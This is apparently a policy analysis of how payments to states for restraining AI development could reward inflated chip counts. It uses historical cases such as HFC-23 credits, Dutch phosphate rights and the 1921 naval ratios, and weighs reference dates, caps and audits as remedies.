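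Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request to tighten the rule, used 163 monitoring reports from the plants. The best evidence comes from two plants that had used up their yearly allowance of output and had to run for a while without earning credits. Both made much less waste gas in those months. One of them, in Changshu, China, averaged a waste ratio of 1.1 per cent from December 2008 to April 2009, while its output of HCFC-22 was normal. When it could earn credits, its waste ratio was above the 1.64 per cent cap the rule set for it. The credits therefore seem to have raised its waste by about half.

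Eleven other plants kept their ratios at or just above their caps, although most ratios had varied much more before the scheme. One Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its output cap, then shut down in April 2008 and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year.

In its *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, the CDM Meth Panel, a group of UN experts who advised the scheme, counted twelve plants that stopped production at the cap, six that continued past it and two that never reached it. The panel noted that waste ratios vary with a plant's workload and the age of its catalyst, and that plants have an ordinary reason to keep the ratio low, since making HFC-23 wastes fluorine. These factors could explain some of the variation, but hardly why a ratio would fall just when credits stopped. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*,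 a peer-reviewed article that also used data from the registered projects, Schneider (2011) concluded that the scheme's rules mainly determined how much HCFC-22 the plants made.

Two plants did not respond to the incentive as expected. In several years they made less HCFC-22 than they could have earned credits for, and one of them also let its waste ratio fall below its cap at times. Carbon Market Watch suggests that the managers either hadn't noticed the incentive or didn't want to exploit it. A finance ministry would probably notice a payment of hundreds of millions of dollars, but some governments might still refuse to exploit the incentive.

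### How much the baselines rose, and whether the payer could refuse

The scheme became public in 2003, but the years that set the caps ran to the end of 2004, so managers had a year or more to make extra gas and secure higher caps. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, estimated the effect at twelve plants in China and Mexico. They projected how each plant's output would have grown from its 2002 level without the scheme, and calculated the caps that would have followed. By their figures, the real caps allowed 9 to 14 per cent more credits than the projected ones.

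Some of that excess may have been ordinary growth. In the projections, HCFC-22 output in all developing countries combined grew by about 26,000 tonnes a year, but China's output alone grew by nearly 50,000 tonnes a year on average between 2002 and 2010.

Munnings and colleagues also argue that the scheme may have done no net harm to the climate. The caps stayed fixed while the plants' output was probably growing, so the plants destroyed some gas without earning credits for it. In the middle scenario, they earned undeserved credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 and destroyed another 5,941 tonnes without earning credits. This close match depends on a growth rate that one expert suggested. With the paper's lower and higher growth rates, the net effect ranges from about 118 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide equivalent to 503 million tonnes less.

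Having payment errors cancel out in the total would be less useful to a restraint fund. A baseline fixed for ten years would underpay a state that was honestly expanding its capacity, and overpaying its neighbour by the same amount wouldn't persuade the underpaid state to stay in the agreement.

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) argued that tighter caps would not be enough, because the board that issued the credits couldn't credibly refuse them. A company first decides whether to start a plant that is profitable only with credits, and the board then decides whether to issue them. The plant destroys most of its waste gas if it gets credits and releases all of it if it doesn't. The board wants lower emissions, so it issues the credits. The company expects this and starts the plant, so emissions end up higher than if the scheme had never existed.

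A payer would face a similar choice if a recipient state bought 50,000 accelerators it didn't need. The payer could refuse to count them, but the state would still have them and might use them. A refusal is more believable here than in Calel's model, partly because a restraint fund would be spending its own money, while the credits cost the board nothing. Also, a state that trained a frontier model on its new chips would lose the payment for its old ones, whereas a new plant had no other credits to lose. The payer's position is weakest against a state like C in the earlier example, which has only a small payment to lose.

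The European Union eventually stopped companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the plants would release about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they left the crediting scheme. The Chinese government then paid to have some of the gas destroyed. According to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, China reported that public funds had helped to prevent 65,300 tonnes of HFC-23 emissions by June 2020. Refusing the credits ended the payments from Europe, but somebody still had to pay the plants to keep destroying the gas.

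### Russia after the safeguards went

Russian plants sold credits through Joint Implementation, a related Kyoto scheme with weaker international oversight. Three large projects there destroyed waste HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that these projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels. The article cites a peer-reviewed study by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, who compared waste generation before and after the plants could earn credits for producing more.

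The Russian comparison is persuasive because the plants, the gases and the buyers stayed the same while the safeguards changed. All three projects also raised their waste in the same year, which would be an odd coincidence if technical problems were the cause. Kollmuss said in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that the researchers couldn't prove fraud, and a Russian adviser rejected the criticism. The difference between fraud and clever plant management hardly matters to a payer, which pays for the extra gas either way.

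Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, found that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably didn't represent real extra reductions. Of the six largest project types, only the destruction of nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants did well overall. A tonne of nitrous oxide earned about 300 credits, against 11,700 for a tonne of HFC-23, so a plant gained much less by making more of it. That probably isn't the whole explanation, but it fits the condition for profitable purchases, since few owners inflate a measure when they gain little by doing so.

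### Factories built to win refrigerant quotas

The Kigali Amendment, agreed in October 2016, limits HFCs, the refrigerants that replaced HCFC-22 and similar gases. China had to hold its HFC production and consumption at a baseline from 2024 and must cut them by 10 per cent by 2029. The baseline is China's average for 2020 to 2022, plus 65 per cent of its earlier baseline for the older gases. Producers therefore knew more than three years ahead which years would count towards the baseline.

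*A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), an article in the trade magazine China Chemical Reporter, says that some producers hurried to finish new plants before the baseline years so they could compete for larger quotas. It reports that yearly capacity grew by 80,000 tonnes for R32, 60,000 for R125 and 30,000 for R134a, three common HFCs. The producers had seen prices rise sharply when quotas made the older refrigerants scarce, and they expected this to happen again. As they expected, HFC prices rose steadily in 2024 and 2025, according to CHEAA, a Chinese appliance industry site.

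There is good evidence that producers raced to build factories, but it is less certain that they then made more gas in 2020 to 2022 just to win quota. Demand was also growing, and a new factory shows only that its owner could have produced more. Climate Control News' *HFC emissions still rising* puts China's HFC consumption in 2023 at 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and VASA's *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total* reports that the baseline lets consumption rise by up to 15 per cent. An inflated baseline would leave room for such a rise, but so would the extra 65 per cent in the formula, and the totals don't separate the two effects.

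The Chinese government froze production capacity for five of the most common HFCs in December 2021, two years before the amendment required a freeze on production. By then two of the three baseline years were almost over, so the freeze came too late to stop a race that had begun before 2020.

This case resembles accelerators more closely than the waste-gas credits do, because companies had to spend money on equipment years in advance. Its quotas also made companies in the same country compete with each other. A restraint fund would do the same if a recipient government divided its payment among companies in proportion to their chips. Each company would then want to buy more chips, even if the national total was capped and the government gained nothing from the purchases.

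### Fishing boats and payments that people expect

Governments have often paid owners to give up fishing boats when a fleet has grown too large for its fish stocks. In *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) note the familiar complaint that new capacity seeps back into the fishery after a buyback. They argue that expecting a buyback also makes investing in boats less risky, so owners may buy more boats than they otherwise would, or keep permits they no longer use.

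Suppose a boat costs $500,000 to build and its owner expects to earn $450,000 from fishing over its life, so building it would lose money. If the owner sees a 30 per cent chance that the government will later buy the ageing boat for $300,000, the expected return rises to $540,000 and building it makes sense, even if no law or budget for a buyback exists yet.

The same arithmetic applies to accelerators. State A's first extra chip would have a net cost of $20,000 and would earn $35,000 over five years under the product formula. Buying it before any fund existed would pay off on average if A saw at least a 57 per cent chance that a future fund would count it. For B, whose first extra chip would earn $86,000, a 23 per cent chance would be enough. This calculation leaves out the value the chip would lose while B waited. It also depends on a finance ministry being willing to bet on a treaty no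 one had drafted, and most ministries would be more cautious than a boat owner who has seen earlier buybacks.

*Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, by Clark, Munro and colleagues, considers whether individual catch quotas would stop expected buybacks from drawing in boats. Each quota owner has a right to a share of the catch and so gains less from adding boats, but the paper concludes that quotas can't be relied on to remove the problem fully. Both papers explain why expected payments draw in capacity, but they are theoretical and give no general figure for how many extra boats buybacks have caused.

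Keeping capacity from returning is a separate problem. According to *Buybacks in Fisheries*, from the commission that manages tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific (IATTC), long-run gains from buybacks depend on limiting the replacement of fishing capital. A payer that bought a state's AI chips would likewise have to stop the state from ordering new ones.

### Unfinished battleships and reactors

When the Washington Naval Conference opened on 12 November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed limiting the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 10:10:6. He presented the ratio as a reflection of existing strength, but existing strength depended on how ships still under construction were counted. The American count reportedly treated a half-finished ship as half a ship, which favoured the United States because it was building many. The Japanese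 delegation first insisted that the real ratio was 100:147:70.5, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War.

If the powers had been dividing money, each $1 billion for the United States would have meant $1 billion for Britain and $600 million for Japan by Hughes's ratio, or $1.47 billion for Britain and $705 million for Japan by Japan's ratio. Britain accepted Hughes's terms even though it could have claimed superiority in ships already at sea. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American strength and accepted 60 in return for a ban on new bases across most of the western Pacific, as the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018) explains. The wider politics therefore affected the result more than bargaining over the count did.

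The battleship *Mutsu* caused the longest argument about what counted as finished. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap her as incomplete. The Japanese replied that the navy had commissioned her a few weeks before the conference and that schoolchildren's donations had paid for much of her construction. Modern history sites still disagree. Naval Gazing treats her as complete, while Navy General Board lists her as under construction when the conference met.

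Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and the other powers demanded ships to restore the ratio. *Smaller Navies*, a newspaper report of December 1921, printed an official statement in which Hughes said the United States would finish two ships that were about 90 per cent complete and scrap two older ones. Britain built two new ships. According to Navy General Board, the treaty ended up with five more battleships than Hughes had first proposed, all because of this dispute.

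Nobody seems to have built a battleship to get a bigger ratio. Hughes announced the ratio and the list of ships on the same day, and a battleship took years to build, so governments could only argue about the status of ships they already had. States would have similar arguments about accelerators. Chips could be on order, in a customs shed, installed without power, or running, and each state would press for the definition that counted the most of its chips.

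The United States paid for unfinished capacity in 1994, when it signed the Agreed Framework with North Korea. North Korea froze a working 5-megawatt reactor, two unfinished reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts, and a partly built plant for extracting plutonium. In return, according to KEDO, the consortium that carried out the deal, the United States promised two modern reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. Under the agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, the oil was to "offset the energy foregone" until the first new reactor was complete.

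The size of the oil payment suggests that the negotiators valued the unfinished reactors almost as if they were running. The 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil would produce about 210 megawatts all year round in an ordinary power station. The three frozen reactors would have had a combined capacity of 255 megawatts, but only one, with a capacity of 5 megawatts, was running. At the same rate per megawatt, North Korea would have received about 10,000 tonnes a year for that reactor alone.

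The new reactors would have supplied about 1,000 megawatts each, in total roughly eight times the frozen capacity and far more than was needed to replace the lost electricity. The United States feared the plutonium that the old reactors could produce, and energy was a convenient unit for the payment to give it up. A payment for AI restraint could likewise be measured in accelerators, while its size depended on how dangerous the payer thought the recipient's programme was.

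There is no sign that North Korea started reactors to raise its payment. It had negotiated fixed amounts with the United States for a fixed list of facilities, so starting another reactor after the signing would have earned it nothing. But the freeze covered only what was on the list. The agreement began to break down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, which could produce a bomb without the frozen reactors. Similarly, if an AI fund paid only for listed clusters, a state could collect the payment and build other clusters elsewhere.

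If full payment for unfinished capacity had applied to every future site, inflating capacity would also have been cheap. A state could likewise build three data centres without servers for roughly the price of one working site. Counting a half-built project as half a finished one, as the Americans reportedly did with ships in 1921, would remove most of that advantage.

### National income and satellite images of lights

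Governments report their own economic growth and can easily exaggerate it. In the peer-reviewed article *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared official growth with changes in night-time light recorded by satellites, which usually increases with economic activity. For the same increase in light, authoritarian governments reported more growth than democracies did. The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many other differences between countries, and the results suggest that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent.

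An economy that really grew by 5 per cent a year would thus appear to grow by 6.75 per cent. After ten years it would be 63 per cent larger, but the official figures would show it as 92 per cent larger, overstating national income by about 18 per cent. A payer that counted a state's chips once and then only added its declared purchases each year could accumulate errors in the same way.

Martinez found a larger gap when governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. Aid, unusually, gives governments a reason to report low figures, because poor countries qualify for grants and cheap loans partly on the basis of low income per person and can lose them as it rises. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found that the difference between autocracies and democracies was larger after a country had lost its eligibility.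 Before then, wanting to keep the aid seems to have curbed governments' desire to look successful.

Governments therefore exaggerated less when aid rules made exaggeration costly. A restraint payment would instead encourage exaggeration, because it rises with the measured figure. Governments that already like to boast about their AI industries would also gain a financial reason to do so.

The lights reveal exaggeration only on average across many countries and years, so they can't establish that a particular government lied in a particular year. They also stayed informative because no payments depended on them. If aid depended on brightness, some governments would put up street lamps to get more of it.

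### Which conditions produced the most inflation

The cases differ in how much notice recipients had of the count, how much it cost them to raise the figure, whether the payment was capped, and who could check the result.

| Scheme | Warning before the count | Cost of raising the figure | Limit on payment | Outside check | Inflation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 credits (CDM) | A year or more | Very low for waste, higher for output | Caps for each plant | Public monitoring reports | Waste up by about half at one plant, caps 9–14% too high |
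| Waste-gas credits in Russia | Years | Very low | Safeguards removed in 2011 | Weak | Waste at unprecedented levels |
| HFC quotas in China | Over three years | New factories | National baseline | Unclear | Early building, effect on output unknown |
| Fishing buybacks | Owners may guess | Boats or unused permits | Varies | Varies | Predicted in theory, no general figure |
| Battleship ratios, 1921 | None | Years of building | Fixed ratio | Ships hard to hide | Disputes over status |
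| Agreed Framework, 1994 | None | Reactors | Fixed amounts | International inspectors | None found |
| Reported growth in autocracies | Permanent | Almost nothing | None | Satellite lights, afterwards | About 35% of growth |

The best-supported explanation is that payments inflate a figure more when it is easier or cheaper to raise, because some of the evidence compares the same plant with and without the payment. The Changshu plant raised its waste ratio by about half by adjusting how it ran. Subsidies raised the number of Chinese patents, which companies could also produce cheaply, by more than 30 per cent, and growth figures in autocracies were inflated by a similar proportion. The HFC-23 caps, which plants could raise only by making more gas for a whole year, rose by much less. These percentages measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a restraint fund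 should expect more inflation in researcher counts and occupancy rates than in chips.

The limits on payment worked better than critics of the HFC-23 scheme acknowledged. Twelve plants stopped production when they reached their output caps, whereas in Russia waste rose to new levels once the safeguards were gone. But the caps also became targets, because a plant that would otherwise have made less had a reason to produce up to its limit. Similarly, if a fund capped the number of accelerators it would pay for at 200,000, the cap would prevent a purchase of half a million chips but might encourage a state with 100,000 to buy another 100,000.

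Advance warning seems to matter, though the evidence for this is weaker. HFC producers had more than three years' warning and built factories, while the navies had none and could only argue. But the navies were also bargaining over one settlement between governments, and a battleship cost far more than any ratio was worth in cash, so there could be several reasons why they did not race to build in 1921.

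Outside checks helped when they could change the payment. The CDM's public monitoring reports let a campaign group expose the waste ratios, and according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, another campaign group, the UN revised the crediting rule in November 2011. The new version lowered the default waste ratio to 1 per cent. By then plants had been earning credits for more than five years. Satellite measurements of night lights exposed exaggerated growth figures, but the exaggeration continued because no government lost money when economists published the results.

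Inflation was also much more profitable for HFC-23 than it would be for accelerators. At €10 a credit, a plant earned more than ten times what it spent destroying the gas. State A would earn only 1.75 times the net cost of its first extra chip, and the payment could stop. Most governments would probably respond less strongly than the chemical companies did, unless the fund paid much more per chip.

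None of the cases shows a state buying hardware to increase a payment. The states that inflated figures did so on paper, and the recipients that built or ran equipment for the payment were companies. The Chinese refrigerant producers are probably the best guide to how a state-owned cloud company would behave, and they started building well before the count. States could increase their capacity more quickly by buying accelerators. If a fund announced its first count a year ahead, states would have time to order accelerators even during a shortage, which is the main argument for a reference date in the past.

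## Reference dates, weights, caps and audits that limit inflation

If a fund pays a state for the accelerators it had on a past date, an accelerator bought today adds nothing to the payment. State A's first extra chip would still have a net cost of $20,000 over five years, but it would earn nothing instead of $35,000. This removes the incentive to buy more completely than any other remedy, without requiring the payer to spend more. But the payer has to choose a date from before states began to expect payments, announce it only after it has passed, and find evidence of how many accelerators each state had then.

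### The Dutch phosphate rights

Dutch dairy farmers have been subject to a reference date set in the past since 2015. Manure contains phosphate, which can pollute water. The European Union let the Netherlands spread more manure than its rules normally allow if the country's livestock produced no more phosphate than in 2002. When milk quotas ended on 31 March 2015, farmers quickly enlarged their herds, which threatened that limit.

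On 2 July 2015 the Dutch government told Parliament it would limit each farm's phosphate through tradable rights. According to the European Commission's *State Aid SA.46349 (2017/N)* (2017), the decision that approved the scheme, a farm's rights depended on the dairy cattle it had that day, and cattle added later didn't count. The scheme didn't begin until 1 January 2018. The authorities said they couldn't realistically assess every farm's true capacity, so they used the herd as a stand-in. They also said a later count would have encouraged farmers to keep or buy cattle while they waited.

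The date did not stop herds from growing. Statistics Netherlands' *Phosphate reduction plan* (2019) reports that the country had to remove 160,000 livestock units to get back under the limit, and a plan that took effect in March 2017 made farms return to their July 2015 size. Farmers may have bought cows for the milk or doubted that the date would hold. A past reference date removes only the incentive to grow that comes from the payment.

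Farmers had filed 8,638 objections to their allocations and 1,395 court appeals by June 2019, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2019), a written exchange between the lower house and the agriculture minister. The scheme covered about 17,800 dairy farms, although some objections came from beef farmers. A hardship rule helped farms whose herds had been unusually small on the reference date, for instance because of building work, animal disease or the farmer's illness. Of the 2,820 farms that applied, 708 had won full or partial relief.

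The courts mostly upheld the date. A group of 51 farmers won a case against the 2017 plan in May of that year, but an appeal court in The Hague reversed the result in October. The court held that farmers could have foreseen new limits once milk quotas ended (van Zandwijk and de Snoo, 2017, *Still take away cows*). By May 2020 the tribunal that hears appeals over the rights had decided 446 cases and upheld 92 of them at least in part. Only seven farmers won on the ground that the scheme placed a disproportionate burden on them. These figures come from a parliamentary question and the minister's reply (Bromet and Schouten, 2020, *Vragen van het lid Bromet (GroenLinks) aan de Minister van Landbouw*).

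Many of the farmers who lost had planned to expand but had not yet done so by July 2015. The minister said that compensating them would have required a much larger cut in everybody else's rights. The College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven (2019), the appeals tribunal, ruled in one case that a farmer who took on investment commitments after the date did so at her own risk, and that the scheme took no account of barn space that was empty on that date. In another case, the College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven (2019) followed the legislature's express wish to leave out expansions that hadn't happened, even when misfortune had interrupted them. Dutch law therefore gave no credit for declared plans, even half-completed ones.

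That strictness had limits. Boerenbusiness' *Dairy farmers are right with phosphate rights* (2022) reports that the tribunal sided with three farmers who had no dairy cows on the reference date, two of them because they were converting to organic farming. The ruling came more than six years after that date. An AI fund would deal with dozens of states instead of thousands of farms, but a state that dislikes its baseline can refuse to sign.

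The Dutch government also had to reserve some rights for successful hardship claims. Partly for this reason, farms with too little land for their own manure lost up to 8.3 per cent of their rights, when 7.3 per cent would have met the limit. By June 2019 the government had nevertheless issued rights for about 85.8 million kilograms of phosphate, above the dairy ceiling of 84.9 million, partly because some beef farmers had received rights too. In response, it temporarily doubled the share of rights it withheld from each sale, from 10 to 20 per cent.

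### How fast a past count goes stale

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If a state's stock grew at that pace, it was 40 per cent of its present size a year ago, a quarter 18 months ago and a tenth 30 months ago. Thirty months is the time that passed between the Dutch reference date and the first phosphate rights.

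Those figures apply a trend in sales to a stock, but a stock grows at the same pace as sales only after sales have grown steadily for some time. An older estimate from Epoch AI has total capacity growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would make the stock of 18 months ago only a sixth of today's. A quarter is the better guess for the near future, because sales grew much faster in 2023 than they have since, and growth may be slowing further.

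Averages also hide large jumps at single sites. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. For a country with one large site, a baseline measured on 1 January 2025 could have been half of one measured seven weeks later.

An old count does harm when states have grown at different rates. If they had all grown at the same rate, it would do little harm, because the formula sets the ratio between payments and the scale factor could make up for the general growth. Suppose states D and E have equal numbers of researchers and 100,000 H100e each, but 18 months ago D already had all of its chips and E had 25,000. Under the product formula, with an exponent of 0.7 on accelerators, a reference date 18 months ago would give E only 38 per cent of D's payment, although E is building much faster and may have the better chance of reaching the frontier.

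An earlier date is also harder to check, because inspectors cannot go back to see what a data centre held in 2024. The payer would have to rely on invoices, serial numbers, meter readings and archived satellite images. Even worldwide sales are uncertain. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90 per cent range from 676,000 to 930,000, and it warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei's chips too literally. A state might also claim to have owned chips that it has since scrapped. A date 6 to 12 months before the announcement seems a reasonable compromise if AI restraint payments are still an obscure idea by then. If governments have been discussing them openly, the payer needs an earlier date and has to accept a more outdated count.

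### Averages, random dates and later updates

A payer can make guessing the date less profitable by averaging a state's stock over several years, as the IMF does with trade and national income. If the baseline is A's average stock over the 36 months before the announcement, and A guesses six months ahead that the announcement is coming, a chip it buys then counts for only 6 of the 36 months. Instead of $35,000 over five years, the chip would earn about $5,800, much less than its net cost of $20,000.

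An averaged count is still out of date. If a state's stock doubles every nine months, its three-year average is 34 per cent of its present stock, about what a single count would have found 14 months ago. Averaging also fails if the payer keeps recalculating the three-year average throughout the agreement. A chip bought on the first day then counts for more each month and counts in full after three years. Over five years it earns the equivalent of three and a half years' full payment, or $24,500, so buying it is profitable again.

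A randomly chosen date better discourages states from renting chips only for the count. The payer could announce that, once the next two years have ended, it will pick one week from them at random as the reference date. Renting an H100 for a week costs about $460, but that week would have only a 1 in 104 chance of being chosen, so the rental would earn A about $340 on average. A state that bought chips and kept them for the whole two years would still gain, so drawing the week from a period already past is safer.

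The baseline will still need updating eventually, and states that expect an update will again have an incentive to buy chips. If A expects a new count after three years, with two years of payments to follow, it can buy chips shortly before the count. Each chip costs about $4,000 a year to hold and adds $7,000 a year to the payment. Companies that expected HFC quotas built factories for the same reason. Setting each new reference date in the past helps only until states notice the pattern and keep their stocks high all the time.

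It is safer to update payments using something the recipient can hardly affect. The fund could fix each state's baseline once and then raise every payment in line with the world's stock of accelerators. With that stock at about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, one more chip in A would raise A's $1 billion payment by about $45 a year. But if payments grew 2.5-fold each year, the fund would owe A almost $98 billion a year after five years. The payer could raise payments by only a fraction of the growth, or set a yearly maximum.

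Leaving the terms alone for a decade would be risky too. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, growth in computing capacity shortens the time a country has to respond if its rival secretly resumes work. In the main example, both countries gain enough from cooperating to pay for the necessary monitoring until about month 19. That date comes from assumed values, but it suggests the parties would want to review the whole agreement, including the payments, after a couple of years.

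### Flatter payments and caps

A payer that must use current counts can pay less for each extra chip. If its formula raises the number of accelerators to the power of 0.3 instead of 0.7, A's gain from its first extra chip falls from $7,000 to $3,000 a year. Five years of payments would total $15,000, which is $5,000 less than the chip's net cost, so A wouldn't buy it. If chips held their value better and the net cost fell to $12,000, A would buy extra chips, but only until it had about 137,000.

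The lower exponent works less well on small states. With researchers still at 0.3 and A still at $1 billion, B's payment rises from $491 million to $935 million and C's from $93 million to $309 million. An extra chip would bring B $14,000 a year and C $18,600, well above the $4,000 a year at which buying becomes profitable. C's incentive is stronger than under the exponent of 0.7. The table shows how many accelerators each state would have if it kept buying until the next chip lost money, assuming it could finance them and the payer counted chips every year.

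| Rule | A (starts with 100,000) | B (20,000) | C (5,000) | Chips bought | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.7 | 646,000 | 2.6m | 258,000 | 3.4m | $19.9bn |
| Exponent 0.7, counting at most 200,000 chips | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 475,000 | $5.3bn |
| Exponent 0.3 | 100,000 | 120,000 | 45,000 | 140,000 | $3.2bn |
| Exponent 0.7, past reference date | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0 | $1.6bn |

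The flatter formula prevents most of the purchases, but it pays B and C more, so if no state buys chips it costs $2.2 billion a year instead of $1.6 billion.

Under the cap of 200,000 chips, A would still buy another 100,000 at a net cost of $2 billion and collect an extra $3.1 billion over five years, for a profit of $1.1 billion. A lower cap of 100,000 would stop A from buying any more, but B and C would still build up to it. Separate caps for each state would prevent this only if they were based on a count that the states can no longer change, which amounts to using a past reference date.

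A simple rule shows how generous a payer can be. At a net cost of $20,000 over five years, nobody gains from buying a chip if:

yearly payment ÷ number of accelerators × exponent ≤ $4,000

With an exponent of 0.3, a state can safely receive up to about $13,300 a year per accelerator. A would receive $10,000, but C would receive almost $62,000. To stop C from buying more accelerators, the fund would have to cut C's payment to $67 million, which may be too little to persuade C to sign.

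The payer could instead give each state a flat sum plus a small amount per chip. At $3,000 per chip, no state would gain from buying more chips. But the flat sum would have to be $700 million to bring A's total to $1 billion, and C would then collect $715 million. The flat sum should therefore depend on something a state can't easily change, such as population or national income, even though neither is a good guide to a state's chance of reaching the frontier.

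Moving weight from chips to researchers would cause a different problem. If accelerators had an exponent of 0.3 and researchers 0.7, one more researcher would bring A $1.4 million a year and C about $750,000, and relabelling an employee as a researcher costs almost nothing. A payer that lowers the weight on chips should therefore let the exponents add up to less than one. Theoretical work on manipulable measures also supports lower weights, which would reduce the damage from a stale reference date. With an exponent of 0.3, E would get 66 per cent of D's payment instead of 38 per cent.

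### Audits and penalties

A past date and a flatter formula don't prevent false reports, so the payer still has to check what states declare. Suppose that inspectors catch a false report with probability q each year, and that a caught state loses the false gain and pays a penalty. Cheating doesn't pay on average if:

penalty ≥ yearly gain from cheating × (1 − q)/q

If A declared 40,000 accelerators that don't exist, the product formula would give it an extra $266 million a year. A penalty of $266 million is enough to deter this if the chance of detection is 50 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent, the penalty has to be nearly $1.1 billion, which is more than A's whole yearly payment. A fund can't easily fine a government, but it can withhold money it already owes. If it kept one year's payment of $1 billion as a deposit, a 21 per cent chance of detection would make cheating unprofitable.

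Inspectors can reach that rate without visiting every site. Suppose A lists 30 data centres and three are fake. Inspectors who visit ten at random have a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one fake, and those who visit five have a 43 per cent chance. If A hides all of its false chips at one site, ten visits would find them only a third of the time. The payer can improve these odds by targeting some visits at sites whose electricity use doesn't match their declared chips.

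Dutch officials also planned to review individually the more than 500 farms that had at least halved their herds since the reference date, and to inspect some of them on site. These were about 3 per cent of farms but accounted for a third of the total reduction in cows, so reviewing them would cover much of the risk of granting rights for cows that farms no longer kept. An AI fund with a past reference date would need a similar check on states that had since sold or re-exported their chips. Dutch farmers who deliberately kept more cattle than their rights allowed also risked up to six years in prison, a deterrent that no fund has against a state.

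*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules for reporting the computing power used to develop a model. Developers would submit itemised reports that auditors can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. Cost and compute would have separate thresholds, so that a false figure for one doesn't hide the other. The rules are meant to stop companies from reporting too little, but checking compute against cost can also expose inflated claims. A state that claims 50,000 H100e should be able to show that somebody paid about $1.5 billion for them.

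Casper and colleagues also recommend updating the accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. In a restraint fund, updates could change the baselines without anyone buying or selling a chip. Moving to the 8-bit definition of the H100e, for example, would halve the count for chips without an 8-bit mode. The fund should convert every chip at the rates in force on the reference date, and use newer definitions only for later counts.

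Audits cost money and use up political goodwill. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring lets both powers gain from cooperating for about 32 months instead of 19, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The model concerns monitoring for secret development, but the same inspectors could also do these audits. If a fund sends them to count chips it could have counted from records, it may have less money and goodwill left for the more important inspections.

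### Paying for chips that a state gives up

A payer could also pay only when a state hands over its accelerators or places them under monitoring. A state that hands over a chip loses its resale value, so buying chips in order to surrender them is profitable only if the payer offers more than their full price. At $30,000 per H100e, the payer could offer up to $30,000 without encouraging purchases, compared with a limit of $20,000 in total if the state kept the chip. The payer can also sell the surrendered chips to a buyer it trusts.

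The fund needs to cut the price it offers for surrendered chips regularly because newer chips cost less per H100e. An offer of $28,000 per H100e would be safe while the only chips available were H100s at $31,000 or more. Once B200s cost $20,000 to $25,000 per H100e, a state could buy them and immediately surrender them to the fund at a profit. The offer therefore has to stay below the price per H100e of the cheapest chips available, including used ones. At that price, a state would keep the chips that earn good rent and surrender the ones that don't.

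Cowsmo's *Phosphate reduction plan splits Dutch dairy farmers apart* reports that the Dutch government paid retiring farmers €1,200 for every animal they got rid of, plus another €1,200 per cow for its phosphate rights. Some of them would probably have retired anyway. A fund that buys accelerators may likewise pay for chips that a state was about to replace.

A state that places its chips under monitoring instead of handing them over can still use them for permitted work and collect rent on them, so a smaller payment would be enough to make it buy more. The purchases would do less harm, because inspectors would see any attempt to use the chips for frontier training, but the state could still expel the inspectors and keep the hardware. Payments for monitored chips should stay below the chips' yearly loss in value minus any rent they earn, so nothing should be paid for a well-used chip.

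Paying states to surrender chips gives them a reason to reveal hidden stock. A state with smuggled accelerators and no seller's record to prove it has them could hand them to an inspector. But a generous price would also attract smugglers, and a state with money and engineers but no chips would receive nothing. Payment on surrender seems best as a small addition to a fixed yearly payment, combined with import limits so that states can't replace the chips they surrender.

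### Late starters

A past reference date rewards states that built early. A state with no accelerators on that date would get nothing under the product formula, however many it could have bought a year later. The European Commission observed that farmers who entered the industry after the Dutch reference date generally had to buy the rights that established farms received free.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. It recommends that the United States be ready to use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual deal. The prediction about China is plausible, although Japan accepted a smaller navy than America's in 1922 in return for other concessions. It may also apply to smaller states that expect to grow quickly. India or Brazil might object more to having their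 present position written into a treaty than to the amount they were offered.

The objection is stronger against a limit on what states may build than against a payment. If everybody stops frontier development, the ban itself keeps states in their present order, and a payment based on old chip counts adds only an insult, which money can partly make up for. If the payer continues frontier development, the recipient falls further behind each year whatever the reference date. A formula can fix only unfairness between recipients, such as D and E.

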